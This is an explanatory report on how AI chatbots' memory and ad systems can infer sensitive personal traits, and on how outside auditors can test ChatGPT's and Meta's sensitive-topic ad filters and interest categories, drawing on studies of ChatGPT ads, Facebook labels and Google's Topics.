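Memory lets a platform combine clues from chats months apart, and it also changes what people say. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) created 300 simulated users, each with 24 traits, including income, citizenship, disability and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users through 80 sessions with an assistant. Every assistant kept a summary of each session, and the researchers used the full set of summaries to guess the traits. Half of the assistants could consult their summaries while talking,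 and the setups were otherwise identical.

The assistants with memory gave better answers, and by the later sessions their records also revealed more about users. The gap generally grew over time. In the first session, when there was nothing to remember, users in both groups revealed the exact value of a trait in about 14% of their messages. In later sessions, once the assistant had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without it.

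The researchers trace this to a feedback loop. A user mentions changing shifts at work, and in a later session the assistant assumes the user works shifts. The user goes along with it and adds a new detail, which goes into the next summary. When the researchers edited out the assistant's mentions of a trait, users' later disclosures of that trait fell about twice as much as the effect on single replies would predict.

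Withholding information did not help users much. When the experiment discouraged users from stating their traits, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the next guess was more likely to be "uninsured", which made guesses more accurate for people without insurance and less accurate for people with it.

Simulated users may be more agreeable than real ones, but a pilot with eight people had results in the same direction. The most practical remedy was instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose personal traits, which reduced the leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. The leakage matters for ads because ChatGPT's personalized replies are among the inputs to ad selection when personalization is on.

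### Three clues to a pregnancy

Small clues can add up quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 2% of a platform's users are pregnant. Over two months, one user asks about alcohol-free cocktails for a wedding, about an aisle seat near the restroom on a flight, and whether a particular brie is pasteurized. She never mentions a pregnancy, and each question has plenty of other explanations. Suppose also that 40%, 30% and 50% of pregnant users ask these respective questions, compared with 10% of other users for each one. The likelihood ratios are then 4, 3 and 5.

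The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

| After the question about | Odds | Probability of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Cocktails | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Aisle seat | 12 to 49 | 20% |
| Brie | 60 to 49 | 55% |

Among 100,000 users, 2,000 are pregnant, and 6% of them (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), or 120 people, ask all three questions. Of the 98,000 who aren't pregnant, 0.1%, or 98 people, also ask all three. So 120 of the 218 people who ask all three questions, or 55%, are pregnant.

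Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent within each group. Among pregnant users, for example, asking about cocktails must make a question about brie no more or less likely. Real clues are rarely independent. A man planning a trip for his pregnant wife might ask all three questions. If people like him raise the share of non-pregnant users who ask all three from 0.1% to 0.4%, the number of such users rises from 98 to 392. The combined ratio then falls from 60 to 15, and the probability that a user who asks all three is pregnant falls to 23%.

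Dependence between questions can also strengthen the evidence. Pregnant women who have read the same list of precautions may ask all the questions on it. If 12% of pregnant users ask all three instead of 6%, the combined ratio is 120 and the probability is 71%. An assessor should measure how often the whole combination occurs in each group, and never multiply separately measured ratios without checking that the questions are independent within each group.

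Even in the original version, the rule misses 1,880 of the 2,000 pregnant users. An advertiser looking for customers might not mind. But a platform could truthfully say that its system fails to detect most pregnancies, even though the system exposes 120 women.

### Age prediction, an official example

In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use and the person's stated age as signals. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. The prediction can override the birth date given at signup, and accounts placed in the teen category get no ads.

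Keeping ads away from children is a good purpose, and it would be hard to do by relying on the birth dates they type in. But the system shows that a platform can estimate a personal trait for hundreds of millions of people without asking them, using signals as ordinary as the time of day.

The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age-detection system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults were placed in the teen version. To correct this, they have to give more personal data, either a selfie or an identity document, to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI defaults to the teen version when it is unsure, which presumably reduces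 the number of minors treated as adults but increases the number of adults treated as minors, and no setting removes both errors.

### A test protocol

The studies above suggest a test that an outside assessor could run without access to the platform's systems, using synthetic users whose traits the assessor already knows.

1. Create pairs of users who are alike except for one sensitive trait. One has kidney disease, say, and the other doesn't. Drawing the remaining traits from census records, as Kaneko and colleagues did, keeps the profiles realistic.
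2. Write ordinary chats for each user about meals, travel, work and money. Have people read the chats and discard any that state the trait or obviously hint at it.
3. Give the chats, without the labels, to several current models and ask for the trait, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. Run the test separately on one chat, on all the chats, and on chats with an assistant that has memory.
4. Compare the guesses with a baseline, meaning the score from always giving the most common answer.
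5. For each trait, report how often the models detect it when it is present and how often they wrongly report it when it is absent.

Llama scored 0.71 on the weighted F1 measure when inferring religion from Indian participants' ChatGPT logs. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so always guessing "Hindu" would score about the same in a representative sample. The participants may not have been representative, but without a baseline for the same people, Llama's score doesn't show that the logs revealed anyone's religion.

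Error rates are more useful when measured separately for people with and without a trait, because the share of a model's reports that are correct depends on how common the trait is. Suppose a model reports a pregnancy for 60 of 100 pregnant test users and for 6 of 100 others. In the test, 60 of its 66 reports are right, or 91%. But the likelihood ratio is 10, so if 2% of real users are pregnant, only 17% of the reports about real users would be right. Publishing the 91% would badly mislead people, while the 17% alone would hide that the chats had raised the estimated probability of pregnancy more than eightfold.

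Tests with synthetic users may overstate how much a platform can infer. If a language model writes the chats, it may give its diabetic characters the habits that language models associate with diabetics, making them easy for another model to identify. Using models from different developers to write the chats and to infer the conditions helps a little. Checking a sample of results against chat histories donated by real people helps more, though few people with the rarest and most sensitive conditions will volunteer.

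### When the guess is wrong

In the invented pregnancy example, 98 of the 218 people who ask all three questions aren't pregnant. One might be avoiding alcohol because of an addiction and have no use for ads for baby clothes. Another might have just had a miscarriage, and showing them those ads would be cruel.

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated 77.2% of the tool's conclusions about them as accurate, but rated 10.2% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that person. Another had asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit.

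Errors are also more common for some groups than others. In the study of donated histories, Llama recognized only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Being misclassified gives people some privacy, but they may also see worse offers based on traits they don't have. Memory can make these errors worse. Kaneko and colleagues found that when an assistant repeated a wrong value, users often didn't correct it, which would have meant disclosing the true one, and the system then recorded the wrong value again.

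### Ability is not proof of use

A platform can fairly reply that all of this concerns only what software could infer. A bank could work out a lot about its customers' marriages from their card payments, but we don't usually assume that it does. OpenAI says that it keeps ads away from sensitive chats and draws on past chats only when the user's settings allow it. Nobody has shown that its ad system infers that a user is pregnant.

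An assessor should write "the chats are enough to infer this" rather than "the platform infers this". But an ad system that learns from clicks or purchases can use a sensitive fact without recording it as a conclusion. Showing that a platform does this requires evidence from the ads people receive or the labels it stores about them.

The ability to make these inferences still matters on its own, because it determines how much could be learned about people if someone steals the chats, a court orders their release or the company changes its policy. The test gives stronger evidence when the models fail it. If several strong models can't tell the kidney patients from their twins, an ad system working from the same text probably can't either, unless it has other data, such as a record of the ads each person has clicked.

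## Testing the filters that keep ads out of sensitive chats

A chatbot company that can tell from someone's recipes that she has kidney disease can still choose not to show her ads in that conversation. Companies do this with sensitive-topic filters, which combine written rules with classifiers (software that sorts text into categories). Outsiders can't inspect the classifiers, but they can read the rules and check whether ads appear where the rules forbid them.

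### OpenAI's rules and how they changed

In January 2026, before the first ads ran, OpenAI said that ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Once ads were running, anyone could have checked that rule by asking about migraines and looking for an ad below the answer.

The rule lasted only until April, when OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default next to medical, legal and financial advice, according to the changelog of its *Ad policies*. The company still keeps ads out of conversations it considers sensitive. It had described the January rule as part of a test, so it broke no permanent commitment. But anyone who still assumes from the announcement that ChatGPT shows no ads next to health questions is wrong.

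The version of 20 November 2026 describes two groups of conversations without ads. The first protects advertisers from appearing beside gore, fraud, hate or sexual content, and it also covers political advocacy, gambling and contentious social or identity issues. The second protects users, and OpenAI gives three examples:

- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT
- a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person
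- personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, a serious illness, urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship

OpenAI says its safeguards consider a conversation's subject, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. It adds that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". Presenting a question as fiction or education doesn't automatically make the conversation eligible for ads either.

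There is a good case for the new rules, because a ban on all health topics would block ads when someone asks which toothbrush to buy, and that protects nobody. But they are much harder to check from outside than the old one. If an ad appears below the question from the woman who had missed two card payments, a tester can't tell whether the filter failed or OpenAI doesn't consider her financial hardship "serious".

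The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could pick out the sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. An assessor can measure part of this difficulty by giving several people the written rules and a few hundred chats, then recording how often they disagree. If careful readers disagree about one chat in ten, nobody can say whether the classifier got those chats right.

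### Which health and finance companies can advertise

OpenAI also restricts who may advertise. It may approve advertisers in the United States, case by case, in these categories:

- **Health:** disease awareness campaigns without policy advocacy, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, consumer medical devices and apps, dietary supplements, dental services, vision services, health insurance, hospitals and urgent care, and medical tests
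- **Finance:** deposit accounts, credit cards, insurance, car loans and leases, mortgages, investing services, personal loans, payment services, financial planning and credit monitoring

Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits health ads, and finance ads need its approval. It bans ads everywhere for debt settlement, credit repair, debt assistance, dating apps and sexual health products.

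These limits block some of the worst ads that could reach someone whose sensitive chat the filter misses. They do less to block ads for ordinary products that suit people in trouble. The woman with three card debts could not see an ad from a debt settlement firm, but she could see one for a personal loan. A brand of low-potassium meals that makes no medical claims might count as general nutrition, which doesn't need approval as a health product.

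### Meta's list

In 2025, Meta announced that it would use Meta AI chats to personalize ads, but said it would exclude the topics of religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership.

| Subject | OpenAI's placement rules | Meta's list |
|---|---|---|
| Health | No ads if a sensitive condition affects the user, a relative or a close friend | Excluded |
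| Money troubles | No ads in cases of serious hardship | Not named |
| Politics | No ads on advocacy or campaigning | Political views excluded |
| Religion and philosophy | Not named, though contentious cultural issues are off limits | Excluded |
| Sexual orientation | Not named, though sexual content and contentious identity issues are off limits | Excluded |
| Race or ethnic origin | Not named, though contentious identity issues are off limits | Excluded |
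| Union membership | Not named | Excluded |

Both companies present their lists as examples, so a missing subject may still have some protection. The omissions do suggest where to test first. A tester might start with debt on Meta's apps, and on ChatGPT with an uncontroversial question about how to fast during Ramadan while working night shifts.

The two companies also promise different things, and each approach leaves its own gaps. OpenAI's placement rules cover where an ad may appear, while Meta's rule covers what information Meta may use to choose one.

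### Proxies that pass the filter

A proxy is a harmless-looking signal that correlates with a sensitive fact closely enough to stand in for it. Arielle Garcia, of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, has objected that advertisers can reach a "proxy audience" through such signals. For example, a platform can block ads in every conversation about kidney disease and still sell advertisers access to people who want low-potassium dinners, many of whom have the disease.

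OpenAI's safeguards consider whether a user discloses a sensitive situation, so they can miss proxies in the user's messages. A person who asks for low-potassium recipes, for example, has disclosed only a food preference.

Ads can also get past the filters because advertisers' context hints can describe people as well as topics. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a real case in which someone asked ChatGPT how to build muscle and received an ad for high-protein meals from HelloFresh. The person had not asked about food, but ChatGPT's answer had mentioned protein, which linked the conversation to the ad. This case is harmless, but the same kind of link could connect a question about swollen ankles to an ad for maternity clothes.

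Zhang and colleagues then measured how much hints raise an ad's rank. They had language models write hints for thousands of ads and compared each ad's rank with and without them, using four ranking models in place of OpenAI's own system. Hints raised ads by an average of roughly half a place to a little over one place. Hints about who the customers are raised ads 0.06 places more than hints about the product. Using more hints raised ads further, from 1.27 places with three hints to 3.16 with 100 in one setup. Competing ads had no hints, so the gains in a real auction may be smaller.

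An advertiser could write dozens of context hints about life on a low-potassium diet without mentioning kidneys. OpenAI says it reviews each ad's title, text, media and landing page, as well as the advertiser and the placement. That list does not include context hints, though OpenAI may review them too. An assessor can test this by attaching a hint that names a medical condition to an innocuous ad and seeing whether OpenAI rejects it.

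Blocking every proxy would be a mistake. Some kidney patients would be glad to learn about the meals, and a filter that treated every diet as a sign of illness would block ads in many ordinary conversations about food. Proxies matter most when they are strong and the person doesn't realize what the ad is based on, so a test should measure how much more often people with the condition see the ad than people without it.

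### Sensitive chats that inform ads elsewhere

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they are starting chemotherapy, and the filter correctly blocks ads. On Tuesday, they ask for help choosing a scarf in a new chat. That chat is about clothing, so it can carry an ad, and if ad personalization is on, OpenAI can use past chats and memory to choose it. The ad might be for headwear for people who have lost their hair.

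OpenAI's November rules would keep ads out of a sensitive chat on Monday, but its *Ad policies* do not specify whether that chat may help choose an ad on Tuesday. OpenAI promises not to use connected medical records, or chats that draw on them, to target ads, but most people who mention an illness have not connected any records. Battelle Media's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) made a broader complaint in February, arguing that OpenAI's pledges still left it free to "target you personally".

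OpenAI may well exclude sensitive chats from personalization. If it does, it could say so in one sentence, and assessors could then test the claim. For now, they should treat the question as open.

Meta's rule fits this problem better, because Meta always shows the ad somewhere other than the chat. Meta says that if its classifier recognizes a conversation as about health, it won't use that topic for ads. The rule is weakest when a conversation covers several topics. A person recovering from a heart attack might ask Meta AI for gentle walks near home, and Meta could discard the heart attack but keep the interest in walking. An ad for walking shoes would then reveal little about the person's health, unless it said something like "for your first steps back."

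### What a 95% filter lets through

Even a filter with clear rules misses some sensitive chats and blocks ads in some ordinary ones. Suppose a filter checks 10 million chats, of which 3% are sensitive. If it catches 95% of the sensitive chats and wrongly blocks ads in 1% of the others, it would miss 15,000 sensitive chats and block ads in 97,000 ordinary ones.

| | Filter blocks ads | Filter allows ads | Total |
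|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive chats | 285,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Ordinary chats | 97,000 | 9,603,000 | 9,700,000 |
| Total | 382,000 | 9,618,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 0.2% of the chats open to ads are sensitive, but in those chats 15,000 people described something painful and became eligible for an ad. About a quarter of the blocked chats were ordinary. Blocking them costs the platform money but does users no harm.

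The average catch rate can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose users state the problem openly in 275,000 sensitive chats and only imply it in another 25,000. A filter that catches 99% of the first group and 51% of the second still catches 95% overall. But 12,250 of its 15,000 misses are chats in which users never named their condition, which are the cases the proxy objection is about. A platform that publishes a single accuracy figure should also have to publish the figure for each group.

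Suppose the platform makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of sensitive chats but wrongly blocks ads in 5% of ordinary ones. The misses fall from 15,000 to 3,000, but the ordinary chats without ads rise from 97,000 to 485,000, another 4% of all ordinary chats. If ads were spread evenly across chats, the platform would lose about $40 million of the $1 billion a year that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in by August. That is a substantial sum, but a company that says it puts trust before revenue could afford it. The filter's numbers here are invented, but every company with such a filter chooses a setting like this, and none has published its choice.

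### Testing with scripted accounts

An outside tester can estimate how often a filter catches sensitive chats by running several versions of the same conversation on scripted test accounts. For kidney disease, four versions are enough to start.

| Version | What the user writes | What OpenAI's rules suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Says she has kidney disease and asks what to eat | No ad |
| In passing | Plans a picnic for ten and mentions that one guest has kidney disease | An ad may appear |
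| Implied | Asks for low-potassium dinners | Unclear |
| Ordinary | Asks for quick dinners | An ad may appear |

The ordinary version is essential because most chats have no ad anyway. If the tester sees no ads in the chats that state the disease, the filter may have blocked them, or no advertiser may have wanted the space. Comparing the two versions separates these explanations:

catch rate = 1 − (ad rate in sensitive chats ÷ ad rate in ordinary chats)

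Suppose the tester runs each version 200 times. Ads appear in 52 of the ordinary chats, 2 of the chats that state the disease and 39 that imply it. The estimated catch rate is 96% for the stated version and 25% for the implied one.

The formula assumes that advertisers want both kinds of chat equally, but a food company might pay more for people on special diets. To address this, the testers could buy an ad themselves, for something like a real recipe website, with a context hint that covers all four versions. Real users would see the ad too, so the landing page should not track anyone.

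Testers also need many chats, because a faulty filter can pass a small test. If a filter misses one sensitive chat in 20, on prompts where 26% of ordinary chats get ads, only 1.3% of the sensitive chats would show an ad. A test of 100 sensitive chats would then show no ads 27% of the time. To support a claim that the filter misses fewer than 5%, the tester needs about 230 sensitive chats without a single ad. If only 2.8% of ordinary chats get ads, the tester needs more than 2,100.

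Wording can also change the results. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested how language models grade the match between ads and queries, changing only the phrase that described the person. Ads for engineering jobs scored 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for people aged 22 to 35, though these are much the same people. A tester who writes one sentence per condition might therefore measure the effect of the wording instead of the condition, so ten phrasings of each would be safer.

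Checking whether a sensitive chat affects later ads takes a second experiment. The tester creates 200 accounts with ad personalization on and randomly picks half of them to chat about kidney disease. A day later, all 200 ask the same ordinary questions about gifts, travel and cooking. Suppose 12 of the accounts with the kidney chat get an ad for something like low-salt food or a blood pressure monitor, compared with 3 of the others. If the first chat made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The tester should then repeat the experiment with personalization off. If the gap disappears, past chats or memory probably caused it; otherwise something else did.

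Counting accounts matters because an account that receives an ad in a sensitive chat may receive it 20 times. That is much weaker evidence of a filter failure than 20 accounts receiving one ad each.

Scripted accounts also differ from people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of ads and profiling on TikTok, covered four topics in one location over ten days. It warns that each simulated teenager had only one interest, while real ones have many, and that new accounts may not show how a platform treats long-time users. The same applies to ChatGPT, where a year of memories could affect ads in ways that a week-old account would not reveal. Finding no effect with new accounts is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

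### Two audits of ChatGPT ads

Two large studies collected ChatGPT ads in 2026. In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts to represent users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The accounts put 335 prompts to ChatGPT over more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about 2.8 ads for every 100 conversations. (At the launch price of six cents a view, the ads would have cost the advertisers roughly $216 in total, a modest price for an audit.)

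According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, accounts from lower-income neighborhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income (an odds ratio of 0.98). Over a difference of $50,000, this compounds, and the odds fall to about 36% of what they were. If accounts from a poorer neighborhood saw ads in 4% of conversations, accounts from a neighborhood $50,000 richer would see them in about 1.5%. Because the ratio is rounded, its true value could be between 0.975 and 0.985, which would put the 36% figure between 28% and 47%.

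The researchers found no statistically significant link between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to draw firm conclusions. They could not say why income mattered. Location is one possible explanation, because the accounts' incomes came from neighborhood data and OpenAI uses general location even with personalization off. The finding is relevant to sensitive inferences because income is a sensitive matter, but it concerns how often ads appeared and doesn't show that OpenAI estimated anyone's income. The study had a very large number of conversations, but income varied across only 91 accounts.

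The second study, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), comes from SE Ranking, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracking ads in ChatGPT. The firm ran 50,006 commercial prompts on 20 subjects in the United States on 23 July, and ads appeared on 25.94% of them. That is about nine times the rate in the academic study, probably in large part because SE Ranking chose prompts from people who sounded ready to buy.

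Ads appeared on 28.69% of the health care prompts, slightly above the overall rate. In Google's AI Mode, a conversational search service, the firm had found ads on only 2.64% of health care prompts, against 29.45% overall. By July, OpenAI's rules allowed ads on many health questions, so ChatGPT's rate doesn't prove that the filter failed, but it does show that ChatGPT was not noticeably withholding ads from commercial prompts because they were about health. Google apparently was, or it had far fewer advertisers for those questions.

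SE Ranking also found that 14.35% of the ads were off topic, meaning they were no more similar in meaning to their prompts than ads and prompts paired at random. The share was 5% for health care and 51.1% for relationships, where a question about dating apps brought up an ad for a clothing and beauty retailer. OpenAI bans ads for dating apps, which may explain why unrelated ads appear there.

An ad unrelated to the prompt may still be based on something else, such as an earlier chat, so it isn't necessarily a privacy success. SE Ranking's method could help with the second experiment described above. After a chat about chemotherapy, a tester could ask about scarves and check whether the ads unrelated to scarves match the chemotherapy chat more often than chance would predict.

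Neither study was designed to measure the filter's mistakes, and neither reported how often ads appear after people disclose an illness or a crisis, how often ads appear when people only imply one, or whether a sensitive chat changes the ads in later conversations. Both studies collected their data in the United States before OpenAI clarified its rules in November.

Of the 15,000 sensitive chats that the filter missed in the invented error table, about 420 would show an ad at the academic study's rate of 2.8%, and about 4,300 would at SE Ranking's rate for health care prompts. The number for a real filter would depend heavily on how much people in distress sound like shoppers. Someone who has just learned that she needs a special diet, for example, may sound a lot like one.

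## Auditing the interest categories used to target ads

A platform can delete the text of a chat and still use the conversation to choose ads. For example, it might keep only the label "healthy cooking" for someone who asks for low-potassium recipes. Ad systems use these labels, called interest categories, to match people with ads. Keeping labels instead of conversations can be more private, but some labels are sensitive in themselves, such as "diabetes", and some harmless ones predict a sensitive fact. Researchers have looked for both kinds on Facebook and Google for more than a decade, and most of their methods would also work on a chatbot.

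### Counting sensitive labels on Facebook

A researcher at a university in Madrid received a Facebook ad inviting him to rent rooms from "people like you" in the gay community. He had never told Facebook his sexual orientation, but he found "Homosexuality" among the interests it had attached to his account. Facebook inferred these interests from people's likes, ad clicks and other activity, and advertisers could choose which ones to target.

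He and two colleagues then tried to count how many other people had such labels. González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018), in *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, started with 4,577 people who had installed the researchers' browser extension, which collected their labels. Between them, these people had 126,192 different labels, too many to read one by one. Software compared each label with 264 words and phrases about politics, religion, health, sexuality and ethnicity, and kept the 4,452 that were closest in meaning. Twelve people with some knowledge of privacy research then sorted these, with five judging each label. A label counted as sensitive if at least three of the five put it under a sensitive subject. Of the 2,092 labels that met this standard, more than half concerned politics.

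The paper reports almost perfect agreement among the judges on which subject a sensitive label belonged to. They agreed less often on whether a label was sensitive at all. All five gave the same answer for only about half of the 4,452 labels. The vote counts imply that two judges picked at random would have agreed 76% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had been guessing. Requiring all five votes would have given a count of 1,221 sensitive labels, and requiring only one would have given 3,398.

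To find out how many people had these labels, the researchers used Facebook's advertising tool, which told advertisers how many users an ad could reach. In the European Union, 73% of Facebook users had at least one of the 500 most common sensitive labels, and 43% had at least one from a strict list of 20, which included "Homosexuality", "Islam" and "Suicide prevention". The strict list is open to dispute, since "Veganism" was one of its three most common labels. The researchers also spent €35 on ads aimed at people with sensitive labels and reached 26,458 people, which showed that Facebook was selling access to such users. Users had added only 0.03% of their sensitive labels themselves.

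Cuevas, González Cabañas and colleagues (2019), in *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?*, repeated the count in 197 countries and found that 67% of users had a sensitive label. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of sensitive data, took effect in May 2018. Nine months later, the share of EU users with a sensitive label was only one percentage point lower than before the law. Facebook had withdrawn 25 of the 2,092 labels, including "Islam", "Christianity" and "Communism".

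These audits counted the labels assigned to users, and those labels may be wrong. Facebook attached "Homosexuality" to 12% of its users in Afghanistan, compared with under 5% worldwide. That probably reflects what people there read or argued about, or errors, more than how many of them were gay. But gay people can face the death penalty in Afghanistan, so the label may be as dangerous for users who aren't gay as for those who are.

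### Meta removes labels, and proxies remain

Meta made a much larger change in 2022. *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) announced that the company would remove targeting options that people might consider sensitive, such as "Chemotherapy", "LGBT culture" and "Jewish holidays". Most ads that already used them could keep running until 17 March.

That spring, The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) compared the audiences of removed labels with those of labels that remained. Meta had removed "BET", the name of a television channel for Black viewers, but kept "BET Hip Hop Awards", and the two audiences overlapped by 99%. It had also removed "Diabetes mellitus awareness" but kept "Sugar substitute", which the medical device company Medtronic had used to advertise an insulin pen. Meta quietly removed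 several of these proxies after The Markup's reporters asked about them.

The removal also hindered some advertisers who had good reasons to reach particular groups. A recruiter for medical studies of gay and bisexual men told The Markup that he had switched from the "LGBT culture" category to "RuPaul's Drag Race". His recruitment stayed steady, which suggests that advertisers with worse motives could also have switched to a related category.

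Auditors can measure how well a label works as a proxy. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, obtained voter records from seven Southern states where voters state their race. They uploaded lists of two million Republicans, two million Democrats and similar lists for racial groups to Facebook's advertising tool. For each label, the tool estimated how many people on each list had it, and the researchers didn't have to buy any ads. They then calculated a skew:

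skew = (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the share of one group with the label and *b* is the share of the other. A skew of 0 means the label is equally common in both groups, and a skew of 1 or −1 means only one group has it. Facebook attached the label "Ted Nugent", a country musician, to 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats, so the skew was 0.40.

The skew can be converted to the likelihood ratio, *a* ÷ *b*, which equals (1 + skew) ÷ (1 − skew). For "Ted Nugent", the ratio is about 2.4. "The Shade Room", the name of a celebrity news company with a largely Black audience, had a skew of 0.88 toward Black voters over white ones, which gives a ratio of about 16. An advertiser who knew only that someone had this label could infer a lot about that person's probable race.

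A label can also be a good proxy for race when it is wrong. Facebook attached "The Breakfast Club (movie)" mostly to Black users, and the researchers suspect its software had confused the 1985 film with a radio show of the same name. The category would still have worked for an advertiser who wanted a Black audience.

Political advertisers used proxies heavily in the month before the 2022 midterm elections. For example, they spent $3.7 million on ads that excluded people labeled "Kid Rock", a musician who supports the Republican Party. Sapiezynski and colleagues found no perfect proxies, and some campaigns may have had innocent reasons for their choices. But advertisers on both sides spent more on labels that skewed toward their own supporters, which is hard to explain by chance. Meta removed another batch of targeting options in March 2024.

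### How few labels single out one person

An advertiser can identify someone by combining labels that many people share. *Unique on Facebook* (González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a user's four rarest labels, or 22 chosen at random, would single that person out with 90% probability. The researchers took the labels of 2,390 users, who had a median of 426 each, and used Facebook's advertising tool to look up how many of 1.5 billion users in 50 countries shared larger and larger combinations of them. The tool reported no number below 20, so they fitted a curve to the shrinking audiences and extended it to the point where only one person was left.

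The estimate relied on extending a curve beyond the data, which is risky, so the researchers tested it by trying to send ads to three members of their own team. They ran 21 campaigns, each aimed at one person using between 5 and 22 of that person's labels. Nine campaigns reached only the intended person, including eight of the nine that used at least 18 labels. The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total. By then, Facebook hid the size of any audience smaller than 1,000, but it still delivered the ads.

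*Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) applied the idea to LinkedIn. On Facebook, an attacker had to learn or guess someone's labels, whereas the LinkedIn attack used details that anyone could look up. An assessor should check whether a platform refuses to deliver an ad to a tiny audience, because hiding the audience's size did not protect anyone in the Facebook test.

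### Google's list without sensitive topics

Google first tried to solve both problems through design with Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which it tested in the Chrome browser in 2021. Chrome sorted people with similar browsing into large groups called cohorts and gave websites only the cohort's number. The numbers had no obvious meaning, so nobody could read a list of cohorts and remove the sensitive ones.

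Google's engineers instead compared how often each cohort's members visited pages on sensitive subjects with how often everyone else did, and planned to withhold any cohort that exceeded the average by more than a set margin. This was better than banning words because it could catch a proxy whatever its name. But a margin in percentage points can miss large relative differences when a condition is rare. If the margin is ten points and 1% of all users read about a certain disease, a cohort in which 9% of members read about it would pass, even though its members are nine times as likely as average to do so.

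Critics found several ways to break FLoC's anonymity, and Google replaced it with a system called Topics, as *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023) recounts. Topics worked like this:

1. Google wrote a list of 349 topics and left out sensitive ones such as ethnicity and sexual orientation, according to *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023).
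2. Chrome used the names of the websites that a person visited to guess their topics. Only sites that took part in the system counted.
3. At the end of each week, Chrome picked the person's five top topics.
4. When an ad company's code on a participating site asked for topics, Chrome gave it up to three, one from each of the last three weeks. It chose each at random from that week's five, so different sites could get different topics. A company could receive a topic only if its code had recently been on a page about that topic when the person visited.
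5. In 5% of cases, Chrome replaced the real topic with a random one from the whole list, so that nobody could be sure a topic was genuine.

The random replacement protected people less than it may seem. Suppose a company can receive the topic "Fitness". If "Fitness" is one of a person's top five topics that week, the company gets it about 19% of the time (95% ÷ 5). If it isn't, the company gets it only when the random replacement picks it, about 0.014% of the time (5% ÷ 349). The company is therefore about 1,300 times as likely to receive "Fitness" if it is among the person's top five than if it isn't. Even for a topic that only one person in 1,000 has among their top five, receiving it once raises the probability that it is genuine to about 57%.

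The main dispute, though, was about identifying people. If two websites each collect a visitor's topics for several weeks, they can compare their lists and try to match visitors. Google's researchers argued in *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023) that Topics made this much harder than third-party cookies did, which are small files that let an outside company recognize the same browser on many sites. Critics replied that the remaining risk was real. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) contains revised results because Google's lead engineer for Topics had found a bug in the paper's simulation.

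The two sides mostly compared Topics with different baselines. It was better for privacy than cookies, which identify a browser with certainty, but worse than telling websites nothing. Omitting sensitive categories from its list of interests also did not resolve whether other categories could serve as proxies for them. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) lists more than a dozen analyses of Topics, including one on inferring people's demographics and sensitive interests from it.

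In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire Topics, citing low adoption. A chatbot company could still copy some of its features. Anyone could read the full list of topics, and websites stopped receiving a topic after three weeks.

### When the settings page stays empty

Platforms often let people see their own labels, but the list may be incomplete. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) tested this in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, using Google's Ad Settings page, which displayed the interests that Google had inferred. Their program, AdFisher, ran 1,000 simulated browsers. Half visited the 100 most popular websites about substance abuse while the other half waited. All then collected the Google ads on a news site.

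The browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites saw ads for the Watershed Rehab center 3,309 times, about 16% of all their ads. The other browsers never saw these ads. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any of the 1,000 browsers.

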